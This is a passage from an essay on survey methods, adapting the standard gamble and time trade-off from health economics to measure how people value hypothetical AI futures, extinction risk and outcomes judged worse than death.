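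This respondent would accept up to a 10% risk of extinction so that elections can overrule the AI systems. With a weight of 0.90, the cautious policy from the earlier example scores slightly higher than the fast one, at 0.931 to 0.925.

Many people would probably stop well short of 10%. The median limit in the informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum was 1%, which is the smallest step in the health script. A study of AI futures would need smaller steps, perhaps down to 0.1% or below.

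A chained gamble would avoid such tiny risks, but it could distort the weights. Suppose the same respondent gives a harsh worldwide dictatorship a weight of 0.50, and the interviewer uses it in place of extinction. To be consistent, they should be indifferent at an 80% chance of the self-governed future. If they require 90% instead, as the health studies suggest they might, the caretaker future gets a weight of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. The extinction risk they seem willing to accept would halve, from 10% to 5%, though their preferences are the same. Direct gambles with finer steps look like the better choice for a first study, even though respondents will find the small probabilities hard to picture.

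### Which outcome goes in the middle

The invented interview compares two AI futures, but a government deciding whether to allow advanced AI at all might care more about how an AI future compares with today's world. To measure this, the interviewer puts the AI future at the top of the scale. Choice A becomes today's world, and Choice B becomes a gamble between the self-governed future and extinction. If a respondent is indifferent when the chance of the self-governed future is 0.90, today's world has a weight of 0.90 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the self-governed future is 1. Rescaling so that today's world is 1 gives the self-governed future a weight of 1/0.90, or about 1.11.

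This version fails for anyone who prefers today's world to the AI future, because they would refuse the gamble even at a 100% chance of the AI future. For them, today's world should be the top outcome and the AI future the middle one.

Everyone also needs to be given the same description of the top outcome. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* used each patient's own favourite and least favourite results as the ends of the scale. That works when each patient is choosing for herself, but one patient's 0.9 can't be compared with another's. A phrase like "the best possible future" would cause the same problem. Suppose two people agree that the caretaker future is 9 units better than extinction. If one of them imagines a best future 10 units better than extinction and the other imagines one 30 units better,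 their answers will be 0.90 and 0.30.

One web page already puts a gamble of this kind to its visitors, as an imaginary global vote on building superintelligent AI. Building it would bring a 90% chance of a utopia with no disease and enormous wealth for all, and a 10% chance that every human dies. The odds never change, so a vote gives only a bound on the weight a visitor puts on today's world. On a scale where the utopia is 1 and extinction is 0, a yes means a weight of 0.90 or less, and a no means 0.90 or more. If, hypothetically, 60% voted yes, the average weight could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94, even assuming that every weight is between 0 and 1. Showing different odds to different visitors would be an easy improvement. The share of yes votes at each set of odds would then show how the weights are spread across visitors, though not any one visitor's weight.

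### Whose lives are at risk

A question about AI can, like the health version, put only the respondent's own life at risk. Choice A is living in the caretaker future. Choice B is a gamble between living in the self-governed future and dying painlessly. The answer shows how good the respondent thinks the caretaker future would be to live in, but it mostly leaves out what they want for other people, including those not yet born.

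A collective gamble, in which everyone dies if the gamble fails, reflects those wishes and is closer to the decision a government would face. More respondents may also refuse to answer it. Wiedermann and Frick report that people often refuse person trade-offs, which ask whose treatment should come first, because they don't want to discriminate. A question about gambling eight billion lives seems at least as likely to offend.

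An interviewer also can't explain the collective gamble with the usual wording, "Of every 100 patients, 90 will live and 10 will die," because that describes separate risks. If every person on Earth took a separate 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die and more than seven billion would survive. A single shared risk of 10% has the same expected number of deaths, but it means a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that everybody does. The wheel still works as a visual aid, as long as respondents understand that one spin decides the outcome for everybody.

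Patients also agree to their own operations, while an extinction risk falls even on people who refuse it. On the web page, for example, the project goes ahead if a majority votes yes. Some respondents may turn down every gamble because they think it wrong to impose one on others. The formula would then give the caretaker future a weight close to 1, as though they hardly minded losing the right to vote.

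A study could separate the two motives by telling one group that everyone has agreed to the gamble and another that 40% of people object. If the average weights were 0.85 and 0.95, the difference of 0.10 would reflect respondents' reluctance to impose the risk on people who object. That reluctance may be a good reason to limit what governments can do, but it doesn't make the caretaker future better to live in, so researchers should report the difference separately. Respondents may need reminding that Choice A also imposes something, since the caretaker future is permanent and people who hate it can't vote it out.

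### What people understand by extinction

Extinction can serve as the zero of a scale only if it means roughly the same thing to everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how 2,507 people in the UK and US judge human extinction. In a first US sample of 183 people, 78% called it bad and 22% did not.

The main experiment adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Someone who thinks mainly of the people killed will pick the first difference, since it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future will pick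 the second, because humanity can recover from the loss of 80% but not from extinction. The researchers describe those who picked the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other groups answered different versions of the question. One group first read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In another group's version, the outcomes with survivors led to a very long future without war, crime or depression. One more version replaced death with sterility, and another replaced people with zebras.

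| Version | UK public: extinction uniquely bad | US public: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |
| Sterility in place of death | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras in place of people | 44% | 35% |

If no catastrophe is 1 and extinction is 0, the second difference is greater than the first only when the 80% catastrophe has a weight above 0.5. The question therefore works like a single gamble fixed at 50/50 odds. Going by their answers, most people in both countries put the loss of 80% of humanity in the lower half of the scale until they hear about the future at stake.

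The effect of the very good future is not a serious problem for a standard gamble. Survival is worth more in that version, so a consistent person should find a bigger gap between survival and extinction. (The text also mentioned that all human knowledge and culture would be lost, which may explain part of the change.) The effect of the reminder is more worrying. The reminder said only that survivors could recover and have a long future, which was already possible in the version without a prompt, yet the share in the UK more than doubled. Apparently many people don't think about what extinction would cut off until someone mentions it.

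In a standard gamble, such a reminder could change the weight of a future it doesn't mention. Suppose a respondent values extinction at 0, the caretaker future at 9 and the self-governed future at 10, on their own scale. They are indifferent when the gamble offers a 9/10, or 0.90, chance of the self-governed future. If the reminder lowers their value for extinction to −40, that chance has to be 49/50, or 0.98. The risk of extinction they will accept has fallen from 10% to 2%, although their opinion of the two AI futures hasn't changed.

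Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, found more stable views in five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. Arguments did little to change how highly they ranked it. These results need not contradict those of Schubert and colleagues, because setting priorities for society is a different task from comparing two catastrophes.

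US participants in Coleman and colleagues' study gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, and thought it would have to be around 30% to become the very highest priority. A respondent who already expects a 5% risk may not believe that the caretaker future carries no risk, or may add their own 5% to whatever risk the interviewer names. The interviewer should therefore explain that the stated figure is the total risk.

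A fixed description of extinction would remove some of the differences between respondents. It should cover how people die and what is lost with them, in about as much detail as the two AI futures get. A study could give half the sample a shorter version to see how much the weights depend on the description. Some differences would remain, because people disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters. Schubert and colleagues put the version without a prompt to a small group who considered reducing risks such as extinction the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. If one of them and someone who doesn't think extinction is bad both gave a weight of 0.90, the two weights would be measured from different zeros, and their average would be hard to interpret.

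## Running a time trade-off

A time trade-off measures the value of a state in years of life, so respondents don't have to think about small probabilities. But it is harder than the standard gamble to adapt to AI futures, because AI may change how long people live.

### The interview

The respondent compares two lives, one of *t* years in the health state being valued and one of *x* years in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer varies *x* until the respondent finds the two lives equally good, and the state's weight is then *x*/*t*. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, credit the method to Torrance and colleagues' work of 1972.

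Suppose *t* is 10 years. The interviewer first offers 10 healthy years, which nearly everyone should prefer to 10 years of illness, and then 0, which means dying at once. As in the standard gamble, anyone who would rather die at once needs a different procedure. For everyone else, the next offer is 5 years, and *x* then moves by a year or six months at a time (Lang, Attema and Lipman, 2023, *The effect of duration and time preference*). A respondent whose indifference point is 7.5 years might choose Life B at 10, Life A at 0, 5, 6 and 7, and Life B at 8, and then be unable to decide at 7.5. The weight is 7.5/10, or 0.75.

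The formula follows from the way QALYs work. If every year of life counts the same whenever it comes, Life A is worth *t* × weight and Life B is worth *x* × 1. At the indifference point these are equal, so

weight = *x*/*t*.

People who care less about distant years don't fit this formula, and analysts may need to correct their answers.

### The EuroQol protocol

The EuroQol Group, which publishes EQ-5D, has a standard computer-based interview called EQ-VT. *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes version 2.1, which the latest UK study used. The interviewer explains the task using life in a wheelchair as an example, then asks the respondent to imagine a much better or much worse state, so that everyone sees the procedures for states better and worse than being dead. The respondent then values three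 practice states, and *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) specifies that one is mild, one severe and one difficult to imagine.

The respondent then values ten states. Each lasts 10 years, and the smallest step is six months, or 0.05 on the scale. The 10-year duration is largely a convention. *The time horizon matters* suggests that many researchers use it to match the original UK study of EQ-5D.

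Afterwards, the respondent sees a screen that ranks the ten states by the weights their answers imply, and can mark any that look wrong. In a trial of this screen, one person in three reconsidered at least one answer. The interviewer doesn't ask for a new value, and the UK researchers left out the marked answers. The standard interview ends with seven choices between pairs of states. The UK researchers dropped these choices after the earlier English study was criticised for how it had combined them with the trade-off answers.

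*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports the results of 1,200 interviews, 1,102 by video call and 98 in person. The worst state has a weight of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the older UK value set and far from the −0.285 in the English one. The English and new UK studies used the same version of EQ-5D, so that version's milder wording of the worst mobility level probably explains little of the gap between the older UK and English figures. NICE turned down the English value set. It confirmed in August 2026 that it will adopt the new one, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

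A study of AI futures could borrow most of this protocol, including the ranking screen. *Unconscious death thoughts* reports that the full procedure has given poor results when people complete it online by themselves, so the study would probably need interviewers too. That would make it far more expensive than a typical AI poll.

### Choices that move the weight

*Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) lists 25 features of a study that may affect its results. The direction of the effect is fairly clear for several of them.

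| Design choice | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowering the healthy years step by step, instead of alternating between high and low offers | 0.10 to 0.15 higher |
| Starting the search at a higher value | Higher |
| Fixing the healthy years and varying the years of illness | Much lower |
| Adding healthy years before both lives, to allow for states worse than being dead | Lower |
| Making no correction for people who care less about distant years | Lower |
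| Leaving out people who refuse to give up any time | Lower |

The third row is the most surprising, because the two versions of the question are mathematically equivalent. Someone who finds 10 years of illness as good as 7 healthy years should also say 10 when asked how many years of illness match 7 healthy ones. If they say 14 instead, their weight falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

The last row can matter just as much. Attema and colleagues cite a review in which an average of 57% of respondents refused to trade any time. These people have a weight of 1. If the other 43% had an average weight of 0.6, the overall average would be 0.83, and leaving out the refusals would lower it to 0.6. Some people who refuse may not have understood the question, but others may have children to raise or believe they have no right to give up any of their life. Refusals are also more common among people with less education,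 so leaving them out makes the sample less representative.

Effects of this size could reverse a policy recommendation. In the earlier invented example, the cautious AI policy overtakes the fast one when the caretaker future's weight rises above 0.88. If the true weight were 0.80, changing the order of the offers could push the measured weight past that threshold. Researchers should therefore publish their exact questions. Tilling and colleagues reviewed 369 time trade-off studies in health and found that two thirds did not report the wording.

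### Does the share stay the same?

Health services apply a weight from a ten-year question to illnesses that last a month or forty years. This is valid only if people would give up the same share of their time whatever the duration, an assumption called constant proportional trade-off. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) gives the example of someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 to avoid an illness. The assumption implies that the same person would give up 2 months out of 10 and 2 days out of 10.

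Attema and Brouwer found sixteen earlier tests of the assumption. Six did not reject it, six found lower weights at longer durations, one found higher weights and three had mixed results. In one of the studies, a quarter of respondents would not trade any time when they had less than a year to live, but did at longer durations. Attema and Brouwer's own experiment, in which students valued back pain, found higher weights at longer durations.

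A more thorough test suggests that the errors are modest for a mild condition. Attema and Brouwer (2011), in *Constantly Proving The Opposite?*, asked 83 students about back pain lasting ten durations, from 1 to 46 years. The average weights ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they followed no clear pattern. Lang and colleagues interviewed 151 UK adults about more serious states and found no difference between durations of 10 and 20 years.

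Even a result that supports the assumption may be misleading. Dolan and Stalmeier (2003) studied 91 people in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs* and concluded that they were using a simple rule of thumb, such as always giving up half the years. Someone who follows this rule says that 10 years in a health state are as good as 5 healthy years, and 20 years as good as 10. These answers imply that they prefer 20 years in the state to 10, but if the state is bad enough, they may choose the 10 years when asked directly.

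Some very poor health states have a maximal endurable time, beyond which living longer in them makes life worse overall. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about choices between lives of different lengths. Almost half had such a limit for some very poor states, ranging from three months to two years. One person said they could "soldier on" for a short period.

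The error can be large. Suppose each of the first two years in a state is worth half a healthy year, and each later year subtracts a tenth of a healthy year. Two years in the state are then worth one healthy year, a weight of 0.5, while ten years are worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 healthy years, a weight of 0.02. A health service that used the ten-year weight for a two-year illness would treat the illness as almost as bad as being dead.

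Living without paid work or a vote might also be pleasant at first and intolerable later. The reader who imagined a world of plenty two years on and called it hell may have meant something like this. Since the caretaker future is permanent, a study should ask about 30 years as well as 10. A respondent who accepts 7 years in place of 10 should accept 21 in place of 30, and accepting only 12 would suggest that the caretaker future gets worse with time.

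A time trade-off about a brief hardship needs a shorter time horizon. The pilot for *Health state utilities associated with post-surgical Staphylococcus aureus infections* described ten years of life, with the infection affecting only the first, and many people would not give up any time to avoid it. The main study used a one-year life instead. A ten-year question about AI could similarly fail to measure how much people want to avoid a year of mass unemployment before new incomes arrive.

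### Seven years in place of ten

The time trade-off has been used outside health. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* (Attema, Krol and colleagues, 2017) asked Dutch adults to choose between 10 years on their current income and fewer years on an income that would let them live comfortably without worries. Each description ended with "Then you die." The estimated value of a healthy year differed considerably between versions of the question, and people were more willing to give up quality of life than years of life.

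An AI version could use the same form. Life A is 10 years in the caretaker future, followed by a painless death. Life B is *x* years in the self-governed future, followed by the same death. If a respondent is indifferent when *x* is 7, the caretaker future has a weight of 7/10, or 0.7. This person would give up three of the ten years to have a say in how AI systems run the economy.

Unlike an illness, which can affect one person alone, a political system affects everyone who lives under it. A respondent with grandchildren might choose Life B at 7 years mainly so that the grandchildren can vote. To find out how good the caretaker future is for the respondent alone, the question could describe two countries, one under each system, that will both continue whatever the respondent chooses. The respondent chooses only which country to live in, and can't move later.

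This weight of 0.7 can't be compared directly with the 0.90 from the invented standard gamble, because zero meant everyone's extinction in the gamble but means the respondent's own death here. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than their own death could consistently give both answers.

The half-year steps may also be too coarse. Some people may care about the vote only enough to give up 1% of a ten-year life, or about five weeks, and the standard protocol can't record a loss that small.

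### Other kinds of time to trade

The years traded could also be years of waiting for the technology, or years of humanity's survival. The same hypothetical answer of 7 years in place of 10 would mean something different in each case.

| What people give up | Option A | Option B | Weight of the caretaker future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of their own life | 10 years in the caretaker future, then their own death | 7 years in the self-governed future, then their own death | 0.7, with their own death at 0 |
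| Years of waiting | 10 years in the caretaker future, starting now | 3 more years of today's world, then 7 in the self-governed future | 0.7 + 0.3 × the weight of today's world |
| Years of humanity's survival | 10,000 years of the caretaker future, then extinction | 7,000 years of the self-governed future, then extinction | 0.7, with extinction at 0 |

Waiting is the most realistic of the three, since governments can slow a technology down. It would also put an amount on the slowdown, which poll questions such as "even if it slows innovation" leave unspecified. But because nobody dies in either option, the answer shows only where the caretaker future falls between today's world and the self-governed one, not where it falls on a scale that starts at death. If today's world has a weight of 0.8, the formula gives the caretaker future a weight of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If the weight of today's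 world is 0.5, the same answer gives 0.85.

This question also has no indifference point for people who prefer today's world to the caretaker future. They would accept any delay, because waiting keeps them in the world they prefer. There could be many such people, since most Americans in Blue Rose's poll opposed a world without work.

The question also has to state the period. The formula counts only the next ten years and assumes that both options lead to the same outcome afterwards. With weights of 0.94 and 0.8, a respondent who counted a century would wait 30 years instead of 3. Older respondents could object to waiting simply because they might not live to see the technology.

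Trading years of humanity's survival measures something closer to the collective gamble, without asking anyone to accept a risk. However, extinction is certain in both options, and only its date differs. The weight of 0.7 also assumes that every year of human history counts the same, and many people may disagree. Someone who cares about the next 200 years and hardly at all about later ones might accept 200 years of the self-governed future in place of 10,000 years of the caretaker future, even if they only slightly preferred the self-governed one. The formula would then give the caretaker future a weight of 0.02, which would mostly reflect their lack of interest in the distant future.

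For a first study, years of the respondent's own life are the best of the three, because people have some idea of what a year of life is worth to them. A question about waiting could follow for those who prefer the caretaker future to today's world.

### When the future changes how long people live

In a health study, the weight describes how good each year is, and the number of years comes from a separate source, such as a clinical trial. Advanced AI might cure cancer or slow ageing, and many people would see a longer life as one of its main attractions. The years respondents trade would then be part of the future they are valuing.

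If the question doesn't state a lifespan, the answers are very hard to interpret. Suppose two people would each give up three years to live in the self-governed future instead of the caretaker future. One expects to live another 40 years in either future, so the weight is 37/40, or about 0.93. The other expects to live another 500 years thanks to medicine, so the weight is 497/500, or about 0.99.

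Fixing the lifespan solves this problem in principle, and it works reasonably well for comparing the caretaker and self-governed futures as long as medicine is equally good in both. Under the assumption of constant proportional trade-off, a respondent who accepts 7 years in place of 10 would also accept 70 in place of 100, so it doesn't matter which lifespan the question uses. But tests of that assumption rarely went beyond 50 years, and nobody knows how people would value the years after age 200.

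Respondents also have to believe the stated lifespan. Lang and colleagues point out that ten years is already far less than most adults expect to live. It may seem absurd in a world with superb medicine. Some of Peasgood and colleagues' interviewees were reluctant to give up years because they hoped for medical breakthroughs, even though the questions had nothing to do with AI. Others might conclude that the AI systems are letting people die, and rate the caretaker future lower as a result. Stating a cause of death that medicine can't prevent might help, as would using a longer lifespan, such as 40 years for a younger respondent.

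Comparisons with today's world are harder to correct. Suppose another respondent finds 10 years in the caretaker future as good as 7 years in today's world. With equal lifespans, today's world is better. But if people would live another 80 years in the caretaker future and only 40 in today's world, the caretaker future is worth 80 × 0.7 = 56 years of today's life, which is more than 40, so it is better. An analyst who fixed the lifespan and never accounted for the extra years would recommend the wrong future.

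Putting lifespan back into the calculation can also count the benefit of a longer life twice. A respondent who ignores the stated lifespan and thinks of the longer life might accept no fewer than 9 years of today's world in place of 10 in the caretaker future. The analyst would then multiply 80 by 0.9 and get 72 years, although the 0.9 already includes that benefit.

A better question for this comparison would give each future its own lifespan. Life A is 80 years in the caretaker future, Life B is *x* years in today's world, and the interviewer varies *x* as before. If the respondent settles on 50 years, the whole of Life A is worth 50 years in today's world, a unit that AI doesn't change. The analyst doesn't need to calculate a weight for each year or assume that the share stays constant. Asking the ten-year question as well would provide a check, since the answer to it implied 56 years.

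This version fails when the AI future offers more than any believable life in today's world. If a 30-year-old would take 500 years in the caretaker future over even 70 more years of today's life, the interviewer can't reach an indifference point by offering a plausible lifespan. The standard gamble can still handle this case because it measures preference with a probability and treats lifespan as part of the description.

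## Outcomes judged worse than death

Many people say they would rather be dead than spend ten years in the worst state that EQ-5D describes, with extreme problems on all five dimensions. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, reports that 63% of respondents in a Polish survey of 1,252 people gave this state a weight below zero, where zero is equivalent to being dead. The usual standard gamble and time trade-off questions can't measure weights below zero, because the risk of death can't exceed 100% and a life can't be shorter than zero years.

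Each method therefore needs a second procedure for these outcomes, and the choice of procedure strongly affects the results. Most researchers have avoided the problem. Of the 369 time trade-off studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, only 29 allowed weights below zero. A study of AI futures couldn't avoid it so easily, because some people may think a permanent tyranny or a world full of suffering is worse than extinction.

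### The gamble below zero

For someone who considers a state worse than being dead, dead becomes the middle outcome, so the interviewer rearranges the gamble. Choice A is now certain death. Choice B offers a probability *p* of full health and a probability 1 − *p* of the state. The worse the state seems, the higher *p* has to be before the respondent will risk it. Dead still counts as 0 and full health as 1, so at the indifference point

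0 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × weight, which gives weight = −*p*/(1 − *p*).

A respondent who is indifferent at a 50% chance of full health gives the state a weight of −1, which is as far below being dead as full health is above it. A respondent who is indifferent only at 90% gives it −9.

### Years below zero

The UK's first EQ-5D study, in the 1990s, used a similar rearrangement for the time trade-off. Respondents chose between dying at once and a ten-year life that began with 10 − *x* years in the state and ended with *x* years in full health. Dying at once is worth 0, so at the indifference point

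0 = (10 − *x*) × weight + *x* × 1, which gives weight = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

This is the gamble's formula with the healthy share of the ten years in place of the chance of full health.

| Chance of full health in the gamble | Healthy years out of ten | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 5 | −1 |
| 90% | 9 | −9 |
| 97.5% | 9.75 | −39 |

The UK interviewers moved *x* in steps of three months, so the lowest weight they could record was −39. Tilling and colleagues calculate that the lowest weight would have been −9 with steps of a year and −119 with steps of a month. The effect of each three-month step on the weight also varies greatly. Raising *x* from 0 to 0.25 lowers the weight by less than 0.03, while the last step, from 9.5 to 9.75, lowers it by 20.

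Torrance's original version put the healthy years first. The UK researchers reversed the order because respondents might otherwise imagine enjoying the good years and then ending their lives before the bad ones began. But with the reversed order, respondents have to imagine a sudden recovery from a terrible illness, which is hard to believe.

A newer method, lead-time trade-off, works on both sides of zero. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead*, took the idea from a 2006 study by Angela Robinson and Anne Spencer. Life B starts with *L* years in full health, the lead time, followed by *T* years in the state. Life A is simply *x* years in full health. Respondents who dread the state can give up part of the lead time to escape it. At the indifference point *x* = *L* + *T* × weight, so

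weight = (*x* − *L*)/*T*.

If *L* and *T* are both 10 years, a respondent who is indifferent at *x* = 5 gives a weight of −0.5. Since *x* can't go below 0, the lowest possible weight is −*L*/*T*, or −1 in this case.

Longer lead times allow lower weights, but they also seem to change people's answers. In earlier trials, respondents gave up more time when they had more to give up, and many gave up all of it even for states that weren't severe. The EuroQol Group therefore developed a composite time trade-off, which Janssen, Oppe and colleagues tested on 121 people in Rotterdam (*Introducing the composite time trade-off*, 2013). The composite method starts with the ordinary ten-year question and switches to lead time only if the respondent gives up all ten healthy years. The lead time is also ten years, so the lowest possible weight is −1. EuroQol's standard interview now uses this method.

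In Rotterdam, answers for the severe states bunched at −1, the lowest value allowed, which suggests some people wanted to go lower. In an earlier study with a floor of −2, 11% of respondents went below −1 for one severe state. *Modifying the Composite Time Trade-Off Method to Improve Its Discriminatory Power* (Jakubczyk, Lipman and colleagues) compared the standard task with two modified ones among 478 students. The average weight of the worst state was −0.53 in the standard task and −2.15 and −2.52 in the modified ones. The modified tasks were harder and produced more inconsistent answers, so confusion may explain part of the difference.

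### How arithmetic changed a national average

One answer of −39 can outweigh dozens of positive ones, so researchers who used the older method rescaled the negative answers to between 0 and −1 before averaging. The British team replaced each negative weight *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*), which equals −*x*/10 for a respondent indifferent at *x* healthy years. The American team divided each negative weight by 39. A respondent indifferent at five healthy years has a raw weight of −1, which becomes −0.5 under the British rule and about −0.03 under the American one. According to *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011), the division by 39 has no theoretical justification and was applied to 26% of the American answers.

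Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of Transformation of Negative Utilities*, tested how much the rule for transforming negative values affects the results. They took every possible move between two of the 243 states in the older EQ-5D and averaged the size of the change in weight. The average was 0.345 for the published UK value set and 0.246 for the American one, as if the British cared considerably more about quality of life. But when the researchers applied the American rule to the British answers, the UK figure fell to 0.255. The difference in rules therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent difference between the two countries.

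In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) found that switching between the same two rules moved 79 of the 243 weights by more than 0.10. They warn that policymakers could reach opposite conclusions depending on the rule.

Newer methods don't remove the problem entirely. Devlin and colleagues interviewed 109 people using a lead time of 15 healthy years followed by ten years in each state, which allowed weights down to −1.5. For the worst state, 16 people used up the whole lead time. The researchers then offered them 20 healthy years followed by only five in the state, and gave −4 to those who still preferred immediate death. The average weight for the worst state was −1.16 with these answers included, −0.79 with a floor of −1.5, and −0.25 when the researchers divided all negative answers by four to bring the minimum to −1.

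The share of health states valued as worse than being dead varies just as much. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that it was over a third in the older UK value set and 5.1% in the English one, although the questionnaire had also changed. *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* applied three statistical models to the same American answers and found 203, 42 and 3 such states out of 243.

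Even one person's answers can conflict. In Devlin and colleagues' study, 83% of respondents gave the worst state a negative weight in the trade-off, yet when they ranked the states beforehand, they put dead last on average. Perhaps people rank states in the order they happen, with illness before death. Respondents might put extinction last among AI futures just as automatically, so an interviewer shouldn't rely on the opening ranking to identify people who think another outcome is worse.

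### Futures worse than extinction

*Drop Dead* (2020), from the Office of Health Economics, notes that if dead is placed at 0, anything worse must have a negative weight. The same is true if extinction is placed at 0. One respondent in the invented chained gamble gave the harsh worldwide dictatorship a weight of 0.50, but another might prefer extinction to a permanent version of it. For that person, Choice A is certain extinction, and Choice B is a gamble between the self-governed future and the permanent dictatorship. If they are indifferent between the two when the self-governed future has a 90% chance, the permanent dictatorship has a weight of −9.

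The older time trade-off is a poor fit here because it puts a recovery after the bad years, which contradicts the word "permanent". The lead-time version puts the good years first and the bad years last. A respondent could compare *x* years in the self-governed future with ten years there followed by ten under the dictatorship, with both options ending in their own death. They would have to accept that they couldn't cut the years under the dictatorship short.

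A floor of −1 would treat someone who gives the dictatorship a weight of −9 the same as someone who gives it −1, and the difference could reverse a policy choice. Suppose one policy leads to the self-governed future with probability 0.95 and the dictatorship with probability 0.05, while another leads to the self-governed future with probability 0.88 and extinction with probability 0.12. If the dictatorship has a weight of −1, the first policy scores 0.90 and the second 0.88. At −9, the first scores 0.50 and the second still scores 0.88. The second policy scores higher whenever the weight is below −1.4, which is just below the floor.

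Without a floor on negative weights, one respondent could determine the average. Suppose 99 people give the dictatorship a weight of 0.30, and one person prefers certain extinction to every gamble the interviewer offers between the self-governed future and the dictatorship. If the highest offer is a 99% chance of the self-governed future, the analyst might record −99 for that person, and the average of all 100 weights would be −0.69. If the highest offer is 99.9%, the recorded weight would be −999 and the average −9.69. With a floor of −1, the average would be 0.29. A study of AI futures needs fine probability steps to measure small extinction risks, but using the same steps for outcomes judged worse than extinction would make this problem worse.

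### Arguments about the floor

Jeff Richardson and Graeme Hawthorne, in a working paper on AQoL, another health questionnaire, argue that a very large negative weight has no meaning and that analysts have to raise it. They favoured a floor of only −0.25, partly because they did not believe that anyone could experience a state as bad as −1. The unequal steps in the older method support part of their case, because the formula doubles the weight when a respondent says 9.75 years rather than 9.5, though the respondent's view is hardly twice as strong.

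The average negative answer hardly changed as the states became more severe, which was also some evidence that negative answers were mostly noise. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, showed that this average was misleading. People start going below zero at different levels of severity, and their first negative answers are close to zero. As states get worse, these new negative answers keep the average from falling much, even while everyone else's answers fall. Among 983 Dutch respondents, 382 never went below zero. Within individuals, each step in severity lowered the weight by an average of 0.041 when it was negative and 0.028 when it was positive. Negative answers therefore carry information at least down to −1, where the Dutch scale stopped, but whether an answer of −39 does is still an open question.

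Nothing in the theory limits values to −1 or above. Devlin and colleagues point out that people sometimes say it would have been better if a torture victim had never been born, even when the suffering was brief. A brief period can cancel out a whole life only if its weight is far below −1. In QALY terms, living to 50 in full health is equivalent to living to 53 in full health and then spending a year at −3. One can disagree with that exchange, but it makes sense. Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, also finds no theoretical lower limit and calls the choice of how to impose one arbitrary.

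Jakubczyk suggests limiting each person's influence, without cutting off their answers, by dividing their losses by the largest loss they report, so that everyone's scale has the same length. Suppose one respondent gives the dictatorship a weight of −1 and another gives it 0.5. Compared with the self-governed future, the first considers the dictatorship twice as big a loss as extinction, and the second considers it half as big. The ordinary average is −0.25, which puts the dictatorship below extinction even though the two views mirror each other. With Jakubczyk's method, the average loss is 0.75 for both outcomes, so the dictatorship ties with extinction at 0. In the Polish data, this method raised the weight of the worst health state from about −0.41 to −0.25. It assumes that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them, which is hard to defend if one person fears torture and another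 only death.

For AI futures, it seems acceptable to apply a floor when checking an average, but a bad idea to impose one in the interview itself. If the interviewer stops at −1, researchers can't recover what respondents would have said beyond that point. Shortening the period in the bad future would allow lower weights. Devlin and colleagues note that five years of lead time and one year in the state allow weights down to −5, although one year of dictatorship may seem more bearable than a lifetime of it. Researchers could then publish the policy scores with floors of −1, −5 and −10, along with the number of people who refused every offer. Those people may consider any gamble with such a future unacceptable, which can't be represented by a number.

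### Worse for me and worse for the world

A person might rather die than live under the dictatorship and still not want humanity to end, perhaps because they think other people would find life there bearable or should decide for themselves whether to go on living. They could, without contradiction, rate the dictatorship −1 on a scale where zero is their own death and 0.2 on a scale where zero is extinction. Someone who expects the regime to favour them might rate it 0.6 on the first scale but −5 on the second because of what it does to everyone else.

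The own-life question also has to specify what respondents know about their own place in the future. Suppose 1% of people are tortured and the rest live as well as in the self-governed future. A respondent who gives a life of torture a weight of −50, and doesn't know which group they will be in, should value this future at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49. If the interviewer promises them a place among the 99%, the value they give it could rise to 1, although the future is just as bad for the victims.

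Health economists have found a smaller difference of this kind. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (2025) investigates why people's willingness to give up years of life depends on whether the years belong to an adult or a child. The gap is likely to be wider with extinction, because choosing it means ending the lives of billions of people who might prefer to live under the dictatorship. As in the collective gamble, some respondents will refuse to impose that on others even if they think extinction is the better outcome, and the interviewer would then wrongly record a weight above zero for the dictatorship. The same check, a second group who are told that everyone has agreed, would help.

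## Correcting answers for attitudes to risk, loss and time

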